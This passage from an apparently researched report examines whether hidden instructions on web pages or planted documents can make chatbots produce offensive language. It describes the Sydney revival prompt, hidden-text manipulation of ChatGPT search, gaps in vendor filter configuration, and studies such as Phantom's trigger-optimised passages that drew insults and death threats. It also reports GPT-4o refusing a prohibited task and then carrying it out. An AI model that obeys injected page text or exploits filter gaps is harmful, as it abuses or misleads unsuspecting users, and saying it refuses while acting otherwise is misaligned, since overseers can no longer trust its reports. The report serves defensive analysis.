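The output filter did best. It judged the answer, so it made no difference whether a user or a page had prompted it. But it acted only after part of the answer had appeared. Deleting bomb instructions halfway through probably removes most of the danger, but a slur is a single word, which a user can read before the filter deletes it. Bomb instructions are also about as clear a violation as there is, and the footnote does not cover what happened to answers that were merely rude.

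Deleting an answer from the screen also left the page's instructions in the context window, where the model read them again before each reply. This would explain why the character survived. The output filter then had to catch every bad answer separately, for as long as the session lasted. (Microsoft had capped the length of sessions in February 2023, at five turns and then six, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About ‘Feelings’* (2023). The company did this because long chats confused the model, but a cap would also have limited how long an injected character could last.)

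### Bring Sydney Back

Microsoft introduced that cap after Bing Chat had become hostile towards several users. The chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told a New York Times columnist that he was not happily married. Greshake and colleagues note that such outbursts happened without any adversarial prompting. Users associated this behaviour with "Sydney", the name Microsoft's developers had used internally for the chatbot. On 22 February a Bloomberg reporter asked whether she could call it Sydney, and the chatbot ended the conversation.

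At the end of April an entrepreneur, Cristiano Giardina, published a web page called "Bring Sydney Back". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen*, a corner of the page held a 160-word prompt that people would have trouble noticing. It described the person talking to the model as a Microsoft developer with complete control over it. Anyone who opened the page in Edge and let the sidebar read it could talk to Sydney again. Sydney asked Giardina to marry it and said that it wanted to be human. The page had more than 1,000 visitors in its first 24 hours.

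Giardina made the page to draw attention to indirect prompt injection, but most of his visitors were presumably willing users rather than victims. They wanted the chatbot that Microsoft had suppressed, and the page delivered the jailbreak for them. This also resembles the footnote in Greshake and colleagues' paper, because typing the name Sydney had ended a conversation in February and a page brought the character back in April. The comparison is loose, since Microsoft was changing Bing Chat daily during the preview.

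The page shows that hidden text could undo a restriction on the chatbot's personality. It is weaker evidence about offensive language, because the remarks TechRadar reports are odd and rather needy but not abusive. They include a proposal of marriage, which is not the kind of text an output filter is meant to block.

Microsoft responded piecemeal, as far as outsiders could see. After the first demonstration, the company told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. Greshake reported that Microsoft had also stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's hosting service, where his demonstration was. Giardina's page stopped working in mid-May. He then put a malicious prompt in a Word document hosted on Microsoft's own cloud service, and the attack worked again, which showed that the model still followed instructions in material it read.

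ChatGPT was vulnerable to similar attacks once plug-ins let it read outside material. Johann Rehberger added instructions to the transcript of one of his YouTube videos. ChatGPT read the transcript, took on the personality of a genie and told a joke.

### The Guardian's camera

By December 2024 ChatGPT had its own search feature, at first for paying customers. The Guardian built a fake product page for a camera and asked ChatGPT about it. heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* reports that when the page contained a hidden instruction to rate the camera only positively, ChatGPT did so despite the negative reviews on the page. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* explains that the newspaper hid the text by giving it the same colour as the background.

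Hidden text also changed the answers when it contained no instructions. This is not prompt injection, but an assistant whose answers are influenced by hidden praise could presumably also repeat a hidden insult.

Giardina had publicly manipulated Bing Chat a year and a half before the Guardian's test, so Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation* is wrong to call the test the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool. The test did show that a second company had launched a search chatbot with a weakness that researchers had already reported to it, since Greshake and colleagues had disclosed their findings to OpenAI as well as Microsoft. OpenAI did not comment on the camera page but said it had protective measures. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher the Guardian consulted, saw a high risk that people would build sites just to manipulate chatbots, but he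 thought OpenAI could solve part of the problem.

Praising a bad camera breaks no rule about offensive language, so the test did not challenge ChatGPT's content filters. The Star's *ChatGPT search is vulnerable, can easily mislead users* (2025) reports that a security researcher had also got the chatbot to return malicious code from a website. Returning malicious code is more harmful, but it does not involve those filters either.

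The security company Tenable was investigating ChatGPT's search at the same time. It found that a site could recognise the search bot from its request headers and show the injected instructions only to the bot. Tenable began trying to report this on 23 December 2024, the day before the Guardian published its article, and the problem had still not been fixed when Tenable wrote its advisory.

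## Which safety filters check text that comes from a page?

In 2023 Bing Chat's filters apparently checked what the user typed and what the model answered, but not the page open in the sidebar. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google now document the filters they offer to developers. On Microsoft's service, at least, a fetched page can still go unchecked unless the developer arranges for it to be checked.

This documentation is for developers who build their own assistants on the companies' models. Copilot, ChatGPT and the Gemini app may have stricter filters, so a default setting for developers is weak evidence of how those products filter text.

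### The user's message

On Foundry, a Microsoft service for building chatbots and agents, classifiers check text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each as safe, low, medium or high. By default, Foundry blocks prompts and answers graded medium or high. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, the input filter in a chat checks the user's latest message.

Suppose the user asks for a short summary of the soup recipe. The filter correctly grades the request safe in all four categories, but the hidden line is on the page, not in the request.

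The default threshold also lets some offensive language through. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is a short outburst that calls somebody stupid, so the filter presumably wouldn't block an assistant from saying that to a user. However, Microsoft's definition of medium severity includes insults and bullying, which isn't quite consistent with the example, so a developer would have to test which insults the filter blocks.

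Developers can change the threshold, but Microsoft's overview labels the settings backwards. It calls "Low" the "least restrictive" and "High" the "most restrictive", although Low flags everything from low severity up and High flags only the worst content. A cautious developer who trusts those labels would pick High, the setting that blocks least.

Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, describes filters with thresholds based on how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. The guide compares a sentence about a robot punching the speaker with one about a robot slashing the speaker up. The punch might get the higher probability, although many people would consider the slashing worse.

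A mild but unmistakable insult could have a high probability of being harassment but a low severity. Google's filter would then block it even at "Block few", the most lenient setting short of off, while Microsoft's default would let it pass. A veiled threat could have a low probability but a high severity, in which case Google's filter would block it only at the strictest setting.

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that scores text in thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, and threatening versions of both. Each score, from 0 to 1, represents the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category. OpenAI reserves "hate" for attacks based on traits such as race, religion or disability, and counts hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. A developer who checked only the hate score could therefore miss most ordinary abuse.

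The model also returns a yes-or-no flag, but a developer can set a threshold $t$ and block any text whose score $s$ satisfies

$$s \geq t$$

A lower $t$ catches more offensive text but also blocks more harmless text. The usual summary of this trade-off is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of offensive texts that the filter flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. A perfect classifier has an area of 1. OpenAI reports that 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier moderation model's average area for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Even with the higher score, a developer using that model would have had to accept many misses or many false alarms. These figures don't describe the current model. OpenAI also warns that scores may shift as it upgrades the model, so a threshold may need adjusting later.

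A separate check looks for jailbreaks in the user's message. Microsoft's version, part of Prompt Shields, looks for attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversation turns, role-play and encoded text. In Microsoft's example, the user tells the model to become an unrestricted chatbot.

### The fetched page

Whether a harm filter on Foundry checks a fetched page depends on where the developer puts the page. If the software pastes the page into the user's latest message, the filter presumably grades both together. If it pastes the page into the system message, a filter that reads only the latest user message will not check it. An agent receives the page as a tool response, which Microsoft treats as a separate checkpoint. That checkpoint is still in preview and works only if the developer adds a control there. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice lists a missing control as one reason harmful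 content can pass through tools.

An agent's filter settings also fully replace those of its model. In an example from Microsoft, a model has a violence check on its input and output. An agent using that model has its own checks on input and output but none on tools, so no filter scans the agent's tool responses for violence.

If a developer requests moderation scores from OpenAI, the scores cover tool outputs in the conversation, which would include a fetched page. Google says its filters can block the input or the response, but does not say whether a page fetched by a tool counts as input.

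Even a harm filter that reads every page would miss many injected instructions, because it looks for offensive content. A polite request for the assistant to be rude to the reader contains no offensive words, so the filter may well rate it safe. The same filter could flag a recipe page where two commenters trade insults, even though nothing on the page is addressed to an AI assistant. Detecting injected instructions requires a different classifier, one that checks whether text on the page is meant to direct the model.

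Prompt Shields includes such a classifier for documents, emails and web pages. It returns true or false, with no severity level to adjust. Microsoft's list of default protections includes the jailbreak check on prompts but no check on documents, which is optional according to Microsoft's configuration guide. (In November 2024, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* still listed the document check as on by default.) To use this check in an ordinary chat, developers have to put special tags around the page to mark it as a document. Microsoft also tells them to escape characters such as line breaks and accented letters so that the system can parse the page.

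Detection does not necessarily stop anything either. For a model, the developer can block the request or only annotate it, and annotation leaves the next step up to the application. Microsoft also estimates that each checkpoint adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, and it advises busy applications to start with only the essential controls. A developer worried about speed might well leave out the check on pages.

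The document shield could also miss an instruction to offend because Microsoft designed it mainly for other harms. Microsoft lists ten classes of instruction that the shield recognises, and none is about abusing the user. Six of them, such as fraud and malware, closely match the six classes of harm in Greshake and colleagues' 2023 paper. The other four are the jailbreak techniques from the check on user messages. An injected instruction that uses role-play might trigger the shield, but a plain request for a ruder tone fits none of the classes well. Microsoft (2025) likewise gives data theft and unintended actions with the user's credentials as examples of the damage from indirect prompt injection.

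The other companies' categories leave a similar gap. None of OpenAI's thirteen moderation categories covers injected instructions. Google has a jailbreak category for prompts designed to bypass safety filters, but a polite request for rude language might not qualify.

### Refusal training

Unlike the filters, refusal training applies to text from a page without any configuration, because the model processes everything in its context window, even if the developer has forgotten a tag or checkpoint. However, the model produces no separate score, so the developer has no threshold to set, and whether it writes the offensive text can depend on how the request is worded.

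Google turns its adjustable filters, including those for harassment and hate speech, off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing the models' inherent safety. Separate protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. An assistant that uses a recent Gemini model with default settings therefore depends mostly on the model itself to avoid insulting people.

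Role confusion threatens this layer, since Ye and colleagues got harmful requests past refusal training by imitating a more trusted role. A model can refuse to explain bomb-making no matter who asks, but a user may reasonably want a comic roast of their own cooking or dialogue for an unpleasant character. Refusing every rude sentence would annoy these users, so the model has to judge whether the person reading the answer asked for the rudeness. It can misjudge this if it mistakes an injected instruction for the user's own request.

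### The answer

An output filter checks what the model has written, no matter who prompted it. Microsoft filters prompts and answers for the same four harm categories, both at medium severity by default. Google can also block an answer, but only if the developer has turned on the relevant filter.

OpenAI's scores do not block anything by themselves. The model generates its answer as usual, and the developer's software has to read the scores and decide whether to show it. OpenAI advises against treating the scores as an automatic verdict, partly because a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag. A moderation step can also return an error instead of a score, and an application that treats the missing score as a pass would show the answer unchecked.

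Meta's Llama Guard leaves even more to the developer. It is a language model that developers can run themselves, and it labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe and gives the category of harm. It has no default place in a browsing assistant, so it checks a page's text only if the developer's software passes that text to it.

| Filter | User's message | Offensive language on a fetched page | Injected instructions on a fetched page | Answer |
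|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | On, at medium severity | Depends on where the page is in the prompt; for agents, only if the developer adds a check | Optional | On, at medium severity |
| OpenAI moderation | Scored on request | Scored on request, if the page is in the conversation | No category | Scored on request; the developer does any blocking |
| Google Gemini filters | Off by default | Not specified | Jailbreak category, off by default; coverage of pages not specified | Off by default |
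| Llama Guard | If the developer sends it | If the developer sends it | Not its purpose | If the developer sends it |

An output filter can miss offensive text that falls below its threshold or that it cannot interpret. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for the four categories on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages. An injected instruction could exploit this by asking for the answer in one of the others, though an insult in that language would offend only a user who understands it.

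A blocklist is a cruder check that can run alongside the classifiers. Microsoft lets developers list terms or character patterns for the filter to act on. This is a sensible way to stop a known slur, since the list matches the word however severe it is in context. But it will miss unfamiliar spellings and insults made of ordinary words. It also cannot distinguish between using an offensive word and mentioning it, a problem that classifiers share to some extent.

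### Answers that appear before the check is complete

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them, so the output filter has to check an answer that isn't finished. A sentence can look harmless until its last word turns it into an insult, and OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate.

By default, Microsoft's Foundry holds back each chunk of an answer, checks it, and then releases or blocks it, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. The user therefore sees the answer in chunks instead of single words. Amazon's Bedrock service also checks buffered chunks before sending them by default, which adds some delay, and offers an asynchronous mode as an alternative, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

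Foundry also has an asynchronous mode, which sends text to the user immediately while the filter checks it in parallel, and stops the stream if the filter finds a violation. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, or roughly 170 English words, so a user could read an entire short, abusive summary before the signal arrived. When Microsoft announced the feature in 2023, it acknowledged that users might see harmful passages, and it recommends that applications remove them afterwards. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and creative writing, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

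OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the model has generated the full answer. To screen the answer before the reader sees it, a developer has to give up streaming and hold back the whole text until the scores arrive. An application that streams anyway can only delete the text later, much as Bing Chat did in 2023.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers show how much the last layer matters. Suppose assistants read hostile pages 10,000 times, each page instructing the model to write something offensive. The model complies in 100 cases, or 1 percent, and an output filter catches 90 percent of the offensive answers. If $N$ is the number of readings, $c$ the compliance rate and $r$ the filter's catch rate, the number of offensive answers that reach users is

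$$N \times c \times (1-r) = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.10 = 10$$

Now suppose the attacker asks for milder or more unusual wording, which the filter recognises only half as often. The catch rate falls to 45 percent:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.55 = 55$$

Halving the catch rate from 90 to 45 percent raises the share of offensive answers that the filter misses from 10 to 55 percent, so five and a half times as many get through. The effect is largest for good filters. Halving a catch rate of 20 percent would raise the missed share only from 80 to 90 percent.

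The calculation holds the model's compliance at 1 percent, but the change in wording could also affect compliance. A model that refuses to write a slur may agree to write a sarcastic remark. If compliance doubled to 2 percent while the catch rate fell to 45 percent, 110 offensive answers would get through, eleven times the original number. Some of them would be less offensive than the original answers, which a simple count doesn't reflect.

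### Why layers can fail together

It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of several layers as if each were a separate roll of the dice. Return to the 100 cases in which the model would comply, and add a filter that stops 90 percent of those pages before the model reads them. If the new filter and the output filter fail independently, each misses one case in ten and only one offensive answer in the 100 gets through. If both fail on the same ten cases, ten get through and the extra filter has achieved nothing. The general rule is

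$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{page filter misses}) \times P(\text{output filter misses} \mid \text{page filter misses})$$

where the last term is the chance that the output filter misses an attack that has already got past the page filter. That chance could be much higher than the output filter's overall miss rate.

One reason is that two layers may use the same classifier. Microsoft says Foundry's guardrails detect harmful content with the classification models of its Azure AI Content Safety service. If the same model grades a page and the answer drawn from it, an insult it underrates on the page will probably get a low grade in the answer too. Separate classifiers trained on similar examples can also share a weakness, so an obscure insult, or one in a less common language, could get past both.

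Configuration can also make several checks fail together. A developer who misunderstands the severity labels may set every checkpoint too leniently, and one who replaces a model's settings with an agent's may drop several checks at once. Attackers add to the problem, because someone who can test an assistant repeatedly will keep only the wordings that pass every layer. The layers' average performance on ordinary test examples is therefore a poor guide to how well they will stop that person's attacks.

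Having several layers helps because they can fail on different attacks. If an attacker needs a long role-play to overcome refusal training, an injection detector has more to recognise. A polite one-line request may slip past that detector, but if the model responds with a blatant slur, the output filter can easily catch it. The hardest case is probably a polite instruction that asks for mild rudeness, since neither the request nor the answer contains much for a filter to find.

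## Can a page make a chatbot produce offensive language?

A page can make at least some models produce offensive language. In 2024, researchers planted one document in a chatbot's collection and got a small open model to insult users and another to threaten to kill them. However, they had full access to both models and tested no output filter. The evidence on newer commercial models is less direct, because in most experiments researchers request dangerous information or count several kinds of harm together.

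A page can contribute to prohibited output in three ways. It may contain instructions to produce offensive language, so that a user who asked about soup gets abuse. It may contain text that weakens the model's refusals, so that a user who asks for prohibited content gets it. Or it may contain nothing malicious, and the model refuses less often simply because it is browsing or working from documents. Instructions of the first kind are the main risk to an unsuspecting user, since weaker refusals affect only users who ask for prohibited content.

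### A command to insult the user

Much of this research uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the same search-and-paste method used by the documentation chatbot that answered as a gerbil. A document planted in the collection being searched serves the same purpose as a hostile web page, but the attacker also has to get the search software to select it.

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, designed a document that the software selects only when a question contains a chosen trigger, such as a brand name. The software represents every passage and question as an embedding, here a list of numbers for the whole text, and picks the five passages most similar to the question. Part of the planted passage is text that an algorithm adjusts to minimise

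$$L_{ret} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\text{sim}(E_p, E_{q_j}) - \text{sim}(E_p, E_{q_j \oplus t})\right]$$

where $E_p$ is the embedding of the planted passage, $q_j$ is a question without the trigger, and $q_j \oplus t$ is the same question with the trigger $t$ added. The loss falls as the passage becomes more similar to questions with the trigger and less similar to the others. People who ask about anything else would rarely set off the attack, which also makes it hard to discover.

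The passage also contains a plain command to the model. If the model refuses, the attacker can use a faster variant of the GCG search to find and add a string that makes the model more likely to comply. Chaudhari and colleagues tested the attack with real search questions and a collection of more than eight million passages. They used 25 questions per trigger and repeated each experiment three times.

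| What the command asked for | Model | Trigger | Success with the plain command | Success with the optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | Vicuna-7B | BMW | 0% | 52% |
| A death threat | Llama-3-8B | BMW | 0% | 28% |
| A hostile answer that opens with hatred of the trigger | Llama-3-8B | Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox | 85–96% | Not needed |
| A hostile answer that opens with hatred of the trigger | Gemma-2B | Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox | 80–91% | Not needed |

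The zeros are probably the most relevant results for a recipe page, because a commenter who wants to cause trouble will usually write an ordinary sentence, and refusal training stopped the ordinary sentence every time. But these results cover only one command on each of two models. A role-play or some other handwritten jailbreak might have worked.

Two of the four models tested expressed hostility towards a third party without a jailbreak. An answer that begins by declaring hatred of a basketball player is rude, and some users would find it offensive, but it's much milder than a death threat. Refusal training evidently didn't prevent such answers, and an output filter set to block only medium or high severity might not either.

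Chaudhari and colleagues report that insults seemed easier to obtain than threats. That is plausible, but the figures of 52 and 28 percent don't establish it because they come from different models. The answers varied so much in style that the researchers judged by hand which were insulting or threatening.

They also attacked Chat with RTX, an Nvidia application that answers questions from files on the user's own computer. With one planted document, they got it to give a hostile answer about Xbox. They did this without knowing how the application searched its files and without optimising a string for the model. But they didn't try to make it produce insults or threats, so the more serious results come only from their laboratory system.

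They discuss output filtering as a possible defence but expect determined attackers to get around it. A filter might have caught the threat in this case. Violence and harassment classifiers are built to detect text such as explicit death threats, and the optimised string that defeated the model's training was not designed to disguise the threat.

### One bad page among real search results

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests more recent models, as AI agents that search the web. The user's question is always harmless. The agent gets genuine search results plus one unreliable website that a language model wrote for the test. If the agent searches several times, the unreliable site appears only in the first set of results, so the agent has a chance to find better information and ignore the site.

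Dong and colleagues wrote 60 test cases for each of five risks: prompt injection, harmful output, bias, hidden advertising and misinformation. They ran all 300 on 17 models, nine of them proprietary, using three search agent designs. The highest attack success rate was 90.5 percent, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest design, which always searches for the user's exact words and passes the results to the model.

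The 90.5 percent success rate covers all five risks, and agents were most susceptible to misinformation that was hard to verify. But the attack failed in only about 28 of the 300 cases, so it must have succeeded in at least about 32 of the 60 harmful-output cases, or just over half.

This shows that one page can lead a commercial model to give harmful answers to users who didn't ask for them. It doesn't show that the answers were offensive, since "harmful output" is a much broader label. Passing on dangerous advice from a plausible website is a different mistake from insulting the reader, since the model may have treated the advice as helpful.

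Dong and colleagues also selected cases in a way that raises the success rates. They kept a case only if a baseline agent failed it with the bad website and passed it without the bad website. This makes sense for a benchmark, because a case that no agent could fail would reveal nothing. But it means that 90.5 percent is the success rate on cases already known to work against one agent, not the chance that an arbitrary bad page will succeed. On the other hand, the researchers didn't tailor the websites to particular agents or tell the language model to make them persuasive, as a real attacker might.

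Some newer models did much better. Agents built on GPT-5 were among the best at being both safe and helpful, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted more than other models. The 90.5 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how the strongest assistants of 2025 behaved, let alone those of 2026.

Dong and colleagues left out complete commercial search products because they needed to alter what the search tool returned. They tested the proprietary models inside their own agents, so the test did not cover any output filter that a company adds to its finished chatbot.

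### Help for a user who wants a prohibited answer

In *Pandora*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied users who wanted prohibited answers. They built four of OpenAI's custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer can create by writing instructions and uploading files. They gave each one files on a different prohibited subject: adult content, harmful and abusive content, privacy violations, and illegal content.

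For harmful and abusive content, the custom GPTs produced a successful answer in 62 percent of tests with GPT-3.5 and 23 percent with GPT-4. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the questions directly, without the files, the rates were 2 percent and zero. Across all four categories, the custom GPTs succeeded in an average of 64.3 percent of tests with GPT-3.5 and 34.8 percent with GPT-4, compared with 3 percent and 1 percent for direct questions.

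The paper gives the number of repetitions as five in one place and ten in another. Ten is more likely, since it would mean 100 tests per category, and a rate of 23 percent is possible with 100 tests but not with 50.

Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the planted files, but their comparison can't isolate the files' effect. The person who builds a custom GPT also writes its standing instructions, and Deng and colleagues used these to tell the model how to use the files. When they questioned ChatGPT directly, it had neither the files nor the instructions. The instructions might therefore account for much of the increase. A better control would have been a custom GPT with the same instructions and harmless files.

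A web page's author has less power than the builder of a custom GPT, because the page doesn't come with a system prompt. A user who writes a page to jailbreak a chatbot can also choose the accompanying question, which makes that case somewhat closer to this experiment. The rates of 62 and 23 percent shouldn't be applied to an innocent visitor to the soup recipe page, whose situation is very different.

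It's also unclear how much offensive language these answers contained. The category includes both harmful and abusive content, and the researchers counted an answer as a success if it was relevant and gave detailed instructions or explanations. That is a reasonable test for dangerous explanations but an odd one for insults, which don't need detail.

Custom GPTs ran on OpenAI's live service, so some output filtering may have been active. Deng and colleagues believed that their method got around OpenAI's detection of malicious content, but they report only the final answers they received. Their rates therefore don't separate failures of refusal training from failures of a filter. The footnote on Bing Chat by Greshake and colleagues gives no numbers, but it is more informative on this point because they saw text appear and then disappear.

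### Models that refuse less when they browse

A browsing agent can refuse less often than a chatbot even when no page it reads is hostile. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 100 prohibited tasks, first in a chat and then as agents that could operate a browser. The work appeared in 2024 as *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, and all the models date from that year or earlier.

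Each task was a request from the user, with one version for a chatbot and one for a browser agent. In one pair, the user asks the chatbot to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and asks the agent to write the email to a named address. The researchers built imitation websites for 77 tasks so that no agent would post abuse or fraud on a real one.

GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of the tasks in chat and 74 percent as a browser agent. Agents built on other models ranged from 67 percent for GPT-4-turbo to 11 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 10 percent for Llama 3.1. Rates differed more than sevenfold among models from the same period, which is a good reason not to generalize about browser agents.

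Of the 100 tasks, 47 asked for harmful content, such as a defamatory post about a president, and 53 for harmful actions, such as repeated attempts to log in to somebody's account. GPT-4o's combined rate of 74 percent means that it attempted at least $74 - 53 = 21$ content tasks, even if it attempted every action. In chat it attempted only 12 of the 100 tasks. So GPT-4o became more willing both to write prohibited text and to perform prohibited actions. These figures don't show how much of that text was offensive language, since the content tasks also included things like misinformation.

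Kumar and colleagues tested whether a long page alone could cause the change. They put the HTML of a Wikipedia page, almost 25,000 tokens long, before the chat requests. This made little difference, although Gemini 1.5 complied somewhat more often. Giving the chatbots imitation tools, such as one for sending email, also had little effect. The researchers suspect that refusal training includes too few examples in which a model acts as an agent, with a record of earlier steps and a changing view of the browser.

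Most of these models didn't become much more likely to produce prohibited text when given a large web page to read, which is mildly reassuring for an assistant that only reads and summarises. An agent that can post comments is a greater worry because it could publish the offensive text where other people will read it.

An agent may refuse a request and still carry it out. In one log, GPT-4o twice declined to help with a prohibited search and then carried on with it. Kumar and colleagues therefore judged the agents' actions and the text they typed into websites. An output filter that checks only the agent's reply to the user would miss an insulting post typed into a form. The researchers turned off Gemini's safety filter in their jailbreaking experiments, so those results can't show what it would have blocked.

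*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar finding by Chiang and colleagues from 2025. Their web agent failed to decline 46.6 percent of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them on its own. An agent can fail to decline a task without completing it, so this figure measures something slightly different from the 74 percent for GPT-4o. Both results suggest a gap between chatbots and agents, but in both cases the harmful request came from the user, not the page.

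### Harmless documents and harmful questions

Retrieval can also weaken refusals in a system that doesn't operate a browser. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. The models answered once without documents and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had chosen for the question. The paragraphs contained no planted text. Llama Guard 2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

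Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with documents than without them. To compare answers based on safe documents with answers based on unsafe ones, the researchers also had two models check whether the paragraphs were safe.

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
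| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents had the larger effect each time they appeared, but they appeared for only 5.3 percent of questions. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers with documents was therefore

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 9.2\%$$

Questions with safe documents contributed 7.5 percentage points to the model's rate of unsafe answers, and questions with unsafe documents contributed 1.7. More than four fifths of the unsafe answers therefore came from questions with safe documents, and a filter that removed every unsafe page would not have prevented most of those answers.

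An and colleagues think Gemma-7B, an apparent exception, looks safer than it is because it can fail to find answers in the documents, including dangerous ones. It also refused 22 percent of harmless questions whose answers were there, often because it wrongly concluded that the information was missing.

The researchers found two ways a safe document led to an unsafe answer. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, as when it used a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to advise someone on avoiding pursuit. At other times it added dangerous information learned in training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that the model is more inclined to help because a request to summarise sources looks unlike the requests in refusal training.

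The prompt may be part of the cause, because An and colleagues used different instructions with and without documents. They also counted a document as unsafe only if both checking models flagged it, so some "safe" documents may have contained useful pieces of a harmful answer. They read a sample themselves and the checks seemed to work well, but it's difficult to rule out such content across more than five thousand questions.

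Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled the documents more carefully. They asked each model 346 harmful questions whose answers were in Wikipedia. They posed each question with no documents, with a set of documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random documents on subjects such as gardening. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly, thereby supplying the harmful information.

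| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave harmful answers far more often when the documents they were given contained the answer. Random documents made harmful answers less common, so extra text alone does not seem to weaken refusals. But part of that apparent safety is superficial. Phi-4 refused one question about violence outright when it had no documents, but when given gardening documents it replied only that they didn't contain the information.

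The results for documents on the same topic only partly agree with the earlier study. According to safety classifiers, Qwen gave clearly more unsafe answers with these documents than with no documents, and Phi-4 gave slightly more. The other three models' rates stayed about the same or fell. Harmless documents can therefore weaken a model's refusals, but this appears to depend on the model, so the claim that retrieval generally makes models less safe is too strong.

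### Questions about hate and the production of hate

Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark includes 20 questions about hate speech, but these are requests for information. The researchers excluded requests to write harmful content because they were studying question answering. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about offensive language. A model could explain how a hate group recruits members without using a slur, or could quote a slur while explaining why it is offensive.

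Hate speech is also missing from the categories with the greatest increases. Those were mainly weapons, drugs, assault, terrorism and cyberattacks, where a document can supply a fact or method that the model lacks or would otherwise withhold. Any chatbot already has the vocabulary for insults, so a document adds little to its ability to produce them. A document could still affect how readily the model uses them, but these questions don't test that.

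Three safety classifiers that could serve as output filters judged all 400 answers that the five models gave to the hate speech questions under the four conditions. Llama Guard flagged 62 of them (15.5 percent), Google's ShieldGemma 66 (16.5 percent) and the Allen Institute's WildGuard 100 (25 percent). A developer's choice of filter would therefore have changed what users saw. Nobody established which answers people would have found offensive, so WildGuard may have caught more bad answers or raised more false alarms.

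The classifiers in these retrieval experiments judged the answers afterwards and didn't block any. The 9.2 percent for Llama-3-8B counts only answers that Llama Guard 2 flagged as unsafe, so the same classifier with the same settings would have blocked all of them if a developer had used it as an output filter. The experiment measures how often the model's refusals failed. It can't measure how often unsafe answers would get past Llama Guard, because any that did weren't counted.

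### From planted documents to live pages

None of these experiments tested a current commercial chatbot, with its maker's output filter running, on a live web page containing instructions to write a slur. Chaudhari and colleagues tried to produce the most similar kind of output, and Dong and colleagues used the most similar setting, with commercial models and real search results.

The two findings together don't show that a bad page can get a modern chatbot to use slurs half the time. A rate for insults can't stand in for a rate for slurs, even on the same model, because a model might jokingly call someone a fool and still refuse to use a racial slur in any context.

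Optimised strings may also work less well on the open web. An and colleagues optimised strings that users could add to their questions to make Llama-3-8B answer 50 questions it normally refused. The strings often worked without documents, but most attempts failed once the software added retrieved paragraphs. When the researchers optimised strings with the paragraphs already in place, adding the strings to the questions made the search program retrieve different paragraphs, and the success rate dropped again. A commenter on a recipe page would face the same problem. Chaudhari and colleagues reduced it by optimising their string over many questions.

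The results for milder hostility are more likely to apply to current models, because the attack was an ordinary sentence. A current model might well follow an injected instruction to be scornful about a brand, since plenty of users legitimately ask for scornful reviews. It is less certain whether the model would be scornful towards the user, and this depends partly on whether it mistakes the page's instruction for the user's own.

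The experiments with browser agents used requests from users, so they didn't test whether an agent that refuses less while browsing also obeys a page's command to produce offensive language more readily than a chatbot would. That is plausible, but models can receive separate training to distrust instructions in tool results, which might protect them against a command on a page even when they would obey the same command from a user.

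A more direct test would use two copies of a harmless page, one with an added instruction to insult the reader and one without. Researchers would ask several current chatbots to summarize each copy many times, and repeat the test with instructions asking for anything from a scornful tone to a slur. They would need help from each chatbot's maker to record the answers before and after the output filter. If they saw only the final answers, they could not tell whether a polite summary meant that the model had ignored the instruction or that it had written an insult and the filter had made it try again.

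## What happens when the offensive words are already on the page?

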